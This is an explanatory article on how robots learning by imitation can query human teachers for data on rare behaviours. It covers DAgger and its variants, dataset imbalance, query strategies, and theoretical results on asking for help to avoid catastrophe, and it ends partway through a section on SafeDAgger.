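# How robots can ask people for training data on rare behaviours

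## Why ordinary robot datasets miss rare behaviours

Many robots now learn tasks from human demonstrations rather than from hand-written programs. A person guides a robot arm through a task dozens or thousands of times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A learning algorithm then uses the recordings to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A policy tends to do well at behaviours that are common in its recordings but badly at those that seldom appear, such as recovering after a cup slips in the gripper. A rare behaviour is one that a robot needs so seldom that ordinary data collection yields few or no examples of it.

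One remedy is to let the robot ask people for help. A query is a request by the robot, or by the system that trains it, for human help that can serve as training data. The teacher is whoever answers, who may be an expert, a remote operator, a paid labeller or the robot's owner. Queries take the teacher's time and attention, and the answers may be wrong. They raise coverage (the share of the situations that matter for which the dataset holds usable examples) only if they come at the right moments. Robots would still need to ask even with better planning at the design stage. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that autonomous robots meet novel situations that no designer can fully list beforehand, and that they cannot count on constant human supervision to resolve them.

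### How imitation drifts off course

The plainest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the teacher's recorded actions and asks nothing further. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, write its training goal as minimising

L(θ) = −E[log π(a | h, g)],

where h is the history of observations, g the task, a the action the teacher took, and π(a | h, g) the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to that action. The average E runs over the recordings. Two things follow from the formula. A kind of moment that makes up one ten-thousandth of the recordings supplies one ten-thousandth of the terms in the average, so the policy can get it wrong at almost no penalty. And the average covers only states that the teacher reached.

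A robot can reach situations missing from its training data even when nothing unusual happens in the world. Suppose it closes its gripper a few millimetres off, leaving the cup at an angle that no recording contains. The policy has no example to follow, and a wrong action takes the robot further from anything the teacher showed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the states the teacher visits can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps. For a 100-step task and an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, that bound is 10 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant. This is a worst case, but some problems do behave this way.

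More recordings of the same sort do not help much, as Ross and colleagues showed with two video games. In the first, a simple linear controller learned to copy a person steering a kart around a track it could fall off. Training on more laps did not reduce its falls per lap, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In the second, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned player often got stuck against one, because the teacher had never been in that position.

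Their remedy was DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a training loop that collects the teacher's answers in the places where the learner actually goes:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot acts under that policy, mistakes included, and the system stores the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action that he or she would have taken there.
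4. The labelled states join all the earlier data in one dataset.
5. The algorithm trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2. After the last round, the trainer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The teacher may also take control part of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with useless states. In the Mario game, a full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Halving the teacher's share of control each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the learner played alone from the second round on. On the kart track, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track.

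These were games with simple controllers, but researchers now use descendants of the loop on large pretrained robot models. The loop has two limits for learning rare behaviours. First, the teacher must label everything, which is easy for a planning program that supplies 5,000 labels a round but tedious for a person. Second, the loop gathers the states that the policy's own errors lead to, but an event that happens once in 2,000 laps will most likely still be missing from twenty laps of data.

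### Three different gaps

People use "rare" for several shortages that call for different remedies.

Some situations are rare, such as a drawer that turns out to have a latch or a dog lying across the corridor. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, notes that logs from working robots follow the natural frequency of events, so routine states dominate them. The team recommends deliberately collecting data on rare states with serious consequences.

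Datasets can also lack examples of how to respond when something goes wrong, even if the problem itself is common. A robot may drop things every day while its dataset holds no example of picking them up again, because skilled teachers seldom drop anything. Resetting as soon as an object slips makes this worse, as the Shanghai team remarks about simulation, because the episode ends before the recovery that the robot will later need. Keeping only successful runs also tilts the data towards behaviour that was already feasible, as Gao and colleagues observe of MimicGen. This program, which adapts human demonstrations to new object positions, turned roughly 200 of them into more than 50,000, but a dataset can grow this way without gaining any new strategies.

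Demonstrations also seldom vary some features of a task. In the Shanghai team's example, every heavy container in the training data happens to be red, so colour predicts weight until someone hands the robot a heavy blue one. Each recording looks normal on its own, so only a comparison across the whole dataset reveals the problem, and adding more recordings of red containers doesn't help. The monograph cites an imitation study in which generalisation improved with the number of environments and objects in the training data, but more demonstrations in environments already covered stopped helping beyond a threshold.

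### What scarcity does to a policy

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in a controlled setting. They used ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects. Their balanced dataset has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. For the unbalanced one, they ordered the tasks by the skill hierarchy of a large pooled robot dataset and drew the number of demonstrations for each from a Pareto distribution, which heavily favours a few tasks. The first task got 46 demonstrations, the second 28, and so on down to 5 for the tenth. They call the first three tasks the head and the other seven the tail. They fine-tuned miniVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), on each dataset, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same settings. A VLA is a large pretrained model that turns camera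 images and a written instruction into robot actions.

| Tasks | Demonstrations, balanced | Demonstrations, unbalanced | Mean success, balanced | Mean success, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 head tasks | 138 | 93 | 74% | 54% |
| 7 tail tasks | 297 | 61 | 43% | 15% |

Success rates fell by about two thirds on rare tasks (the tail) and by about a quarter on common ones (the head). The drop varied widely between tasks. Success at putting the bowl on top of the cabinet fell from 52% to zero when its demonstrations were cut from 47 to 8, while success at pushing the plate to the front of the stove fell only from 29% to 26% when its demonstrations were cut from 39 to 9.

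The two datasets differ in size as well as balance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance. The balanced dataset has 435 demonstrations, and the unbalanced one has 154, about a third as many. Results on one task show that dataset size matters. Success at picking up the bowl next to the plate dropped from 79% to 57%, even though both datasets had 46 demonstrations of that task. A fairer test would have compared the unbalanced dataset with 154 demonstrations spread evenly over the ten tasks.

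In image recognition, the usual remedy for unbalanced data is resampling, which draws scarce examples more often during training. Zhu and colleagues drew demonstrations of each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is the number of demonstrations of that task. Setting q = 1 keeps the original proportions, and q = 0 gives every task an equal share. With q = 0.25, the rarest task's share rose from about 3% to 8%, and mean success over the ten tasks rose from 26.5% to 27.1%. The milder settings of 0.5 and 0.75 lowered mean success to 25.1%. These averages could hide a gain on rare tasks that was cancelled by a loss on common ones. Still, Zhu and colleagues explain convincingly why resampling helps so little. If a task has five demonstrations, resampling only repeats those five, with the same objects in the same places.

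To find where in a task the failures occur, they then split each run into the approach, which ends when the gripper is close to the object, and the execution that follows. On the tail tasks, the unbalanced data multiplied the risk of failure during the approach by about 4.0, and the risk of failure after a good approach by about 1.6. They conclude that scarcity mainly harms spatial reasoning. The ratios may overstate the contrast, because approach failures were uncommon to begin with, whereas execution already failed about half the time, so its risk could at most double. Calculated from the published per-task figures, the two rises are almost equal in percentage points, from roughly 13% to 44% for the approach and from 51% to 81% for the execution.

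The proposed fix, Approaching-Phase Augmentation, still raised mean success from 26.5% to 36.1%. It cuts the approach segments out of head-task demonstrations, swaps in an object from a tail task, renders the scene again, and labels it "approach the [object]". It also rewrites the original instructions to begin with the same phrase. Neither change worked alone, with success at 26.0% using only the new instructions and 26.9% using only the new scenes. Six generated examples per task gave the best result, while nine reduced success to 32.0%. On a physical arm, with six tasks, 4 to 20 demonstrations of each and a different pretrained model, the method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%.

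Even so, 36.1% is well below the 52% achieved with the balanced dataset on the same ten tasks. The method could borrow approaches because the head tasks contain many of them, but it could not have borrowed a recovery from a slip if no one had recorded one. Gao and colleagues describe the same limit for demonstration augmentation in general, saying that it extends known skills to new conditions but cannot supply a grasp or contact strategy that is absent from the source data. The robot needs new examples to learn those, and a person is the most direct source.

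### What a robot can ask, and who decides when

The several types of queries differ in how much work the teacher must do and in what must exist before the teacher can answer.

- A label states the right action, or some other judgement, for a state that the system has already recorded. DAgger runs on labels.
- A comparison says which of two recorded or proposed behaviours is better. It is quick to give and carries little information.
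- A correction changes what the robot is doing at that moment, for instance by nudging the arm or taking over the controls.
- A demonstration shows the whole task, or a stretch of it, from a given starting point.
- A request for an example of a named kind asks the teacher to bring about something in particular, such as a grasp that slips and the recovery from it.

The last item is a kind of demonstration, but it is worth listing separately because the teacher creates the situation instead of waiting for it. Labels, comparisons of recorded behaviour and corrections can be given only once the situation has occurred.

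An intervention is a stretch of time in which the teacher takes over control. In human-gated methods, the teacher watches the robot and decides when to step in, while in robot-gated methods, the robot decides and calls the teacher. According to *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the main drawback of human gating is that a person has to monitor the robot continuously. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) adds that this makes such methods hard to scale to fleets of robots. Some designs use no gate. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions while both are active.

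Robot gating requires less human attention, but it leaves the robot with less information for deciding when to call. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) formalises this. A human gate depends on the state, the action the robot proposes, and the action the human would take. The robot doesn't know the third when it decides whether to call, so it must use a substitute, commonly an estimate of novelty (how unlike the training data the present state is) or of risk (how likely the robot is to fail from here). Once the human is in control, their action is known, so the rule for handing control back can use all three. When to call is still an open research problem for the newest models. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which applies robot gating to VLAs, treats the moment of takeover as a key influence on the quality of the resulting data.

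### The arithmetic of a 1-in-2,000 event

Suppose that an event occurs in 1 of every 2,000 episodes, independently each time. If a team records 1,000 ordinary episodes, the probability that none contains the event is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. The team would need about 6,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, and one occurrence gives a robot little to learn a reaction from. Even DROID, a large open dataset that 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect, has only about 76,000 trajectories. At the same rate, it would contain about 38 occurrences, scattered across its 564 scenes.

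Now suppose the robot runs for 10,000 episodes with a query budget, a limit on how often it may call on the teacher, of 1% of episodes. The event happens about five times. If the robot's rule for asking catches 80% of the occurrences, four of its 100 questions, or 4%, concern the event. If it had picked 100 episodes at random, the expected share would have been 0.05%, and the team would probably have got no examples. The rule therefore yields 80 times as many examples of the event per question as random selection would on average. Of the other 96 questions, some may fill other gaps, and some will be false alarms.

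The rule does not make the event more frequent. The event occurred five times in 10,000 episodes, so even a perfect rule would have caught only five instead of four. A team that wants 50 examples must run the robot for about 100,000 episodes or make the event happen. It can stage the event or ask the teacher for examples of that kind, and a later section covers the second approach and its experiments. Staging is easiest in simulation, where the Shanghai team notes that one can produce a slip 1,000 times. However, a model then computes the consequences, and someone has to check them against real physics. For dangerous events on real machines, the monograph recommends controlled disturbances and safe stand-in tasks over actual accidents.

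The robot did not recognise the fifth occurrence, so it is among the 9,900 episodes that the robot did not ask about. The team cannot work out the 80% from the queried data, which show four successes of the rule and no failures. To find the miss, someone would have to audit the other episodes, and a random audit of 1,000 of them would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Misses may also have something in common. If the rule overlooks every slip that involves a transparent cup, each round of training will improve the policy on other slips but not on those, and the team's records will show no sign of the problem.

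Rare behaviours are also scarce in trials of the finished robot. If a robot fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, this upper bound is 0.3%, six times the rate of the event in the example. Lowering it to 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 episodes without a failure, all under the conditions that the robot will meet in use. Experiments on physical robots are usually far smaller, and according to the Shanghai team, the success rates are based on tens or hundreds of trials. Zhu and colleagues ran each task on their physical arm 20 times, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure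 rate of about one in seven.

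## What theory proves about asking for help

Proofs can answer questions that trials on physical robots are too small to settle, such as how a rule for asking for help behaves over a million steps, or whether it allows an accident that the teacher would cause once in a billion runs. But the proofs cover simplified robots and teachers, and each result below holds only under stated conditions, some of which real robots clearly violate.

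### Waiting for a rare case

If a situation occurs independently with probability p in each episode, it takes an average of 1/p episodes to appear once and k/p to appear k times. As with the 1-in-2,000 event described earlier, no rule for asking shortens this wait. A good rule can only reduce the number of questions the robot asks about other things in the meantime.

How much a robot can reduce its questions depends on what one answer reveals about other situations. Suppose a robot handles 2,000 kinds of object, all equally often, and its teacher grips every kind the same way except one. If the exceptional kind looks odd, the robot can ask only about that kind. If nothing distinguishes it, and an answer about one kind reveals nothing about the others, the robot has to ask about each kind when it first appears. The exception first appears after 2,000 episodes on average, and by then the robot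 will have asked about roughly 1,000 kinds.

A teacher might grip objects firmly above a certain weight and gently below it. If the robot can choose which object to ask about, it can find where the grip changes among 2,000 objects with 11 questions, by repeatedly halving the range of weights in which the change might lie. Such large reductions in the number of questions come from regularities in the teacher's behaviour. Many rare behaviours are isolated exceptions, which have no such regularities to exploit.

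### A rule for asking a teacher who makes mistakes

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, work out how many questions a robot needs when its teacher sometimes gives wrong answers. Selective sampling is a form of learning in which cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides, for each, whether to pay for its label. Their imitation algorithm, RAVIOLI, runs for T episodes of H steps and does the following at every step:

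1. A model fitted to the earlier answers scores the possible actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest score.
2. The algorithm searches a whole class of models for the one that differs most from the fitted model in the present state, among those that still agree closely with its predictions in the states the robot has asked about.
3. It compares this difference with the margin, which is the gap between the predicted probabilities of the best action and the runner-up.
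4. If the difference is large enough to overturn the choice of action, the robot asks, and the answer goes into the next fit.

Suppose the fitted model gives regripping a cup an 80% chance of being the teacher's choice and letting go 20%, so the margin is 0.6. If the other candidate models give margins between 0.35 and 0.85, regripping is the likelier choice under all of them, and the robot does not ask. If their margins go as low as −0.1, letting go is likelier under at least one of them, and the robot asks. Because the robot acts before it asks, the answer improves later behaviour but cannot prevent a mistake in the current action.

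The guarantee requires that some model in the class describes the teacher correctly. The teacher may err at random, but the right action must be the most likely answer. Sekhari and colleagues require it to lead by a clear margin only in the states that a teacher free of random errors would reach. They limit the requirement because a human driver may be confident in ordinary traffic but quite unsure in an emergency they have hardly ever faced.

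Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most about

H·M + H²·r·E / ε²

for any margin ε one cares to choose. M counts the steps, over all episodes, at which the error-free teacher would have been in a state with a margin of ε or less. The term r is the extra loss from predicting the answers while still learning, compared with using the best model from the start. For a finite class, it is at most about the logarithm of the number of models. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest list of situations in which each new one can still surprise a learner who knows the answers to all the earlier ones. The bound on how far the robot's total reward falls short of the error-free teacher's has the same form without E.

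If the teacher has a clear margin everywhere on that path, M is zero, and the number of questions hardly grows as the robot runs more episodes. The division by ε² reflects the extra questions needed when answers are unreliable. For the majority of several independent answers to be right at least 95% of the time, 7 answers are enough if the teacher is right 80% of the time (a margin of 0.6 between two actions), but about 65 are needed if the teacher is right 60% of the time (a margin of 0.2).

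For the robot with 2,000 unrelated kinds of object, E is about 2,000, so the bound guarantees no savings. No algorithm can avoid this kind of problem in every case. For one-step decisions, Sekhari and colleagues construct a case in which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions in T rounds makes at least √T more errors than the best policy. Over a million rounds, the learner must either ask at least 1,000 questions or make at least 1,000 extra errors.

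Recording demonstrations from an unreliable teacher can be far worse than asking. The same paper describes tasks for which the number of demonstrations needed grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even though the teacher always has a margin of at least a quarter. A 20-step task would need on the order of a million demonstrations. One reason is that an early mistake can make the rest of a demonstration useless, whereas a robot that asks can gather answers about the states that matter.

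Two extensions address whom the robot asks and what it asks them. The first covers several teachers with different strengths, such as one driver who knows motorways and another who knows city streets. The robot puts each question to all of them and can then follow, for instance, the majority of those who are confident. The second, again for one-step decisions, covers a teacher who only says whether the robot's chosen action was right. Such questions are easier to answer, but the guarantee is weaker because the robot must sometimes act on a guess to learn anything. Most of this disadvantage disappears if the robot can ask about another action at the same time without carrying it out. The experiments with RAVIOLI itself use only cartpole, a simulated pole balanced on a cart. RAVIOLI matched methods that ask at every step while asking far fewer questions, but cartpole provides little evidence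 about rare behaviours.

### Paying by the demonstration or by the answer

Whether asking beats recording also depends on how one counts the cost. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from a result that Foster, Block and Misra obtained in 2024: if the cost is the number of demonstrations, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning in general. With N demonstrations and B candidate policies, one of which is exactly the teacher's, cloning falls short of the teacher by at most about

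R·log B / N,

where R is the largest total reward that an episode can give. The reasoning is short. A candidate that has agreed with the teacher throughout N demonstrations will disagree somewhere in a new one with a probability of at most about log B/N, and a disagreement can cost no more than R.

This bound does not include the length of the task, but the number of recorded steps still depends on it. Suppose that each of the H steps can earn one unit of reward, so R = H. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a given shortfall is then proportional to H. Each demonstration has H steps, so the number of recorded steps grows as H².

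Li and Zhang propose STAGGER, a variant of DAgger that buys labels one state at a time. It runs the current policy, picks one state from the run at random, asks the teacher for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next run. After N answers, the shortfall is at most about

μ·H·log B / N,

where μ is the recovery cost, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight after it. Disagreements at a typical state become rarer in proportion to 1/N, there are H chances per episode to make one, and each costs at most μ.

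If one answer costs C times as much as one recorded step, the budget for N answers pays for C·N/H demonstrations, which gives cloning a bound of R·H·log B/(C·N). STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. With R = 100 and μ = 5, the guarantees are equal when an answer costs 20 times as much as a recorded step. If one wrong action can lose everything, μ equals R and STAGGER's advantage disappears, because C is at least 1. On this accounting, the case for asking is stronger when the robot can recover from its mistakes.

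When mistakes are recoverable, simulations agree with the theory. Li and Zhang trained policies on four standard locomotion tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, using previously trained neural networks as teachers. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. Unlike people, these teachers never tire or give contradictory labels. The tasks also use continuous actions, while the proofs cover discrete ones.

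Most teams already have some demonstrations before their robot asks anything. WARM-STAGGER uses them to rule out every candidate policy that contradicts a recorded action, and then asks about single states as before. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone. It can also do much better than either, as an artificial example of a walk along a cliff shows:

- On the cliff edge, any wrong action sends the robot over, with no way back.
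- Now and then, even the teacher drifts from the edge onto a safe slope, and the right action there leads back to the edge.
- A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where the robot stays stuck for the whole episode unless it knows how to leave.

The teacher never enters the rest area, so no number of demonstrations will show the way out, which is the sort of rare behaviour that ordinary datasets lack. Cloning can succeed only if it learns the right action almost everywhere on the slope. STAGGER starts with no knowledge and falls off the cliff in its early runs, so it learns about the edge slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations, reaches the rest area safely, and needs only a handful of questions to learn the way out. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, 200 recorded steps were too few to give this benefit, but 800 steps improved learning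 considerably.

Counting by demonstration suits a robot whose teacher spends most of the effort on setup, such as travelling to the site, putting on a teleoperation rig or resetting the scene. Once the run starts, another 20 seconds takes little extra effort. Counting by state suits a delivery robot that stops and sends a picture to a remote operator, or a team that labels stored images. Interventions fall between the two, because a short stretch of correction may take less effort than separate answers about every state in it. Li and Zhang leave that case to future work.

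They also don't count the robot's own running time, which favours STAGGER. It takes one label from each run, so the 1,200 labels they allowed for two of their tasks could require 1,200 runs. That matters little in simulation, but at five minutes a run it would occupy a physical arm for 100 hours.

### Acting only where plausible models agree

The guarantees for RAVIOLI and STAGGER concern total or average performance over episodes that start afresh, but a robot at work may be unable to start afresh after a bad mistake. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) analyse a robot that learns in a single run with no resets. They want to ensure that events that are very unlikely with the teacher in charge stay unlikely with the robot in charge.

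The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the teacher, each with a prior weight. Whenever the teacher acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the models that gave that action a high probability. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands over to the teacher with the probability that remains.

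For example, suppose a cup starts to slip and two models of the teacher are still plausible:

| | Set the cup down | Keep moving | Ask the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the teacher | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model B of the teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| What the robot does | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If a third plausible model predicted that the teacher would always set the cup down, the robot would never keep moving on its own. It would set the cup down with probability 0.5 and ask with probability 0.5.

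Because the robot uses the lowest value, its own chance of taking an action never exceeds the teacher's, as long as the true model is among those it considers plausible. The total chance of an action can be higher, because the teacher sometimes takes over. If model A is the true one, "keep moving" happens with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 if the teacher had acted throughout. In general, if q is the probability of asking, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as under the teacher, and an action that the teacher would never take never happens.

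Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model ever drops out with a probability of at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the robot asks less and less. The cubes of its asking probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

s = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. A finite total means that the asking probability must shrink towards zero, but the robot may still ask now and then for ever. That suits rare situations, since one that first turns up after a year can still divide the models.

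They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models of the agent, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly do not match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 20 runs, and no client left. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked at about 4% of those steps. The formula gives an extremely loose bound. With equal prior weights and the α that they used, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the total it bounds can have been no more than about 487.

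The central theorem concerns a bad event that would happen within t steps with probability p if the teacher acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays among those taken seriously, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)·s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

The bound goes to zero as p does, however bad the event is. But the denominator grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the bound falls very slowly. With the most favourable values the formula allows for two actions (α = 1 and w = 1) and a run of only 100 steps, the bound drops below 100% only when p is less than about 10⁻³⁹. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently unlikely disasters stay unlikely, but it gives no usable figure for any accident that an engineer would list as a hazard.

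The protection is also one-sided. According to Cohen and colleagues, the imitator would not cause any event that the teacher never would, but it may never cause some events that the teacher would. This helps prevent new accidents, but it does not ensure that the robot performs a rare recovery as often as the teacher would.

They caution that the list must contain the true model and that someone must choose α sensibly without knowing w. They suggest starting with a period in which the teacher always acts, which usually raises the weight of the true model quickly. This helps little if most of the candidates behave almost identically during that period, which is likely if they differ only in how they handle something rare.

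### When one mistake ends everything

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the payoffs from each round, so good rounds can't make up for a disaster as they could if payoffs were added. In their model, the payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without an irreparable mistake, given that none has happened so far. The product is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. A robot with a 99.9% chance in each round looks nearly perfect on average, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

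In each round, the robot sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the teacher shows the action they would take, and the robot takes it. The robot never learns the payoffs; at most, it observes whether a catastrophe occurred. Its regret is the teacher's chance of surviving the run minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the robot asks to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

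Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing the teacher's action from an earlier situation in a new one lowers the robot's chance of getting through the round by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. They call this local generalization.

Even so, the first result is negative. In the worst case, any robot whose rate of asking shrinks to zero has a regret that approaches 1, even though the teacher is perfectly safe. The proof uses a world in which situations are points on a line from 0 to 1. The line is cut into many equal sections, and a coin toss for each decides which of two actions is safe there, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the borders of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it is as dangerous as local generalization allows.

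Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the robot guesses wrongly in about half of them, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. The risk from each is at most 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the robot with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival. Because no single action looks reckless, a test of a few hundred rounds would probably find nothing wrong.

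Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the teacher's policy is less irregular. They show that regret and the share of questions can both go to zero if the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are tolerable. They give two versions of this condition. The first limits the class's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best learner. The second limits its VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers, and also requires that situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The coin-toss world fails both versions because it needs a separate answer for every section and the number of sections grows without limit.

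Their algorithm combines an ordinary learner with two reasons to ask. The robot asks at random in a small share of rounds, which supplies the learner with data. It also asks, even in a familiar situation, when its proposed action has no precedent, meaning a similar enough earlier situation in which it asked for this second reason and the teacher chose that action. The learner limits how many mistakes the robot makes, the precedent limits how bad each one is, and multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret.

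A robot that only avoids catastrophe might do nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards, in a world where some actions permanently close off other states. In one example, the robot has two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. It cannot tell them apart without help. Some earlier theory avoids this problem by judging the robot only on how it acts in the states it reaches. A robot stuck in the low-reward state then counts as a success, because no other action there would earn more. The 2025 paper instead compares the robot's total reward with the teacher's when the two start from the same state and act separately.

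The proof reduces this problem to simpler ones in three steps. The first step adapts a learner that needs an answer in every round so that it works with answers in randomly selected rounds. The second adds questions in unfamiliar situations, which yields a learner that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the teacher. This last step requires no change to the algorithm, and the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on irreversible damage.

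Both the shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Dividing by T gives the share of rounds with a question. Leaving out constants, it works out as follows:

| Dimensions | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The constants may change these figures a great deal, but the trend is discouraging for a robot with cameras and many joints, because the questions have to cover the whole space of situations and the volume of that space grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect an initial set of demonstrations to reduce the number of questions considerably, but have not proved it.

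### How well real robots meet the conditions

These guarantees only compare the robot with its teacher. If a tired operator drops one glass in a hundred, a robot that does the same has met its target. Only Sekhari and colleagues separate the teacher's random errors from the policy that the robot should learn, and in their setting repeated answers help only if the errors are independent. If several people misjudge a wet floor in the same way, asking all of them will not reveal the mistake. A later section covers how often real teachers err.

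The teacher must also behave the same way no matter how often the robot asks. The theorem on unlikely events in Cohen and colleagues explicitly requires that neither the world nor the teacher react to the record of who chose which action. An operator breaks this condition if, after answering 50 needless calls, they approve the next one without looking. So does a pedestrian who steps aside for a robot but not for a person.

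The results differ most in when the robot needs the answer. In RAVIOLI and STAGGER, the robot has already acted when it asks, so a labeller could in principle answer the next day. The results on catastrophes require an answer before the robot acts, and they assume that nothing changes while it waits. A home robot holding a cup can usually wait. A car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in the five seconds that a remote operator might need to understand the scene. If the car brakes while it waits, braking is also an action, and its risk compounds with each wait. If each wait carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, a robot that asks 500 times has only a 61% chance of getting through all the waits safely, however good the answers are.

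Local generalization is the hardest condition to meet for rare behaviours. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, and if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the images would place the two far apart. The robot needs to measure exactly how far the present situation is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need the description itself. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge nobody has built. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because without one the robot cannot avoid catastrophe even when the teacher's policy is learnable in the ordinary sense.

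Suppose a drawer looks like all the others except for a small latch, which changes the robot's description of the scene by only 0.01. If pulling the drawer hard causes irreparable damage half the time, L must be at least 50, and the bounds on regret grow in proportion to L. If the cameras cannot see the latch, no value of L is large enough. The robot then finds a close precedent for pulling, so it pulls without asking.

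All five papers also assume that the correct description of the teacher is among the candidates the robot considers. Large neural networks can represent many policies, but no one can search them all as the proofs require, so a practical system compares only a few. Suppose none of these policies handles transparent cups correctly, because they all learned from the same recordings of opaque ones. They may then agree on the wrong grip, and a robot that asks for help only when its policies disagree will not ask. Further answers about opaque cups would only make the policies agree more closely.

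## Simulation experiments on when a robot should ask

A working robot computes one or two numbers at each step and asks when a number passes a threshold, rather than searching through every candidate policy as the proofs require. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers proposed three main options for this number: a prediction of how much the robot's action differs from the teacher's, the disagreement among several copies of the policy, and an estimate of the chance of failure. They tested these mostly in simulators, where a crash does no damage and a program can play the teacher. Two methods from 2025 are attempts to improve either the number or the way the threshold is set.

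### Predicted disagreement with the teacher

A robot cannot compare its action with the teacher's before it asks, but it can learn to predict how the comparison would turn out. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, define the gap in state s as

ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²,

where π(s) is the robot's action and π*(s) the teacher's. Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network on states where both actions are known, so that it learns to predict whether the gap exceeds a threshold τ. When it predicts a large gap, the teacher takes over, and only those states join the dataset. The experiments counted only the steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, and set τ to 0.0025. A steering difference of more than 0.05 therefore counted as unsafe, as it did in about 22% of the initial training examples.

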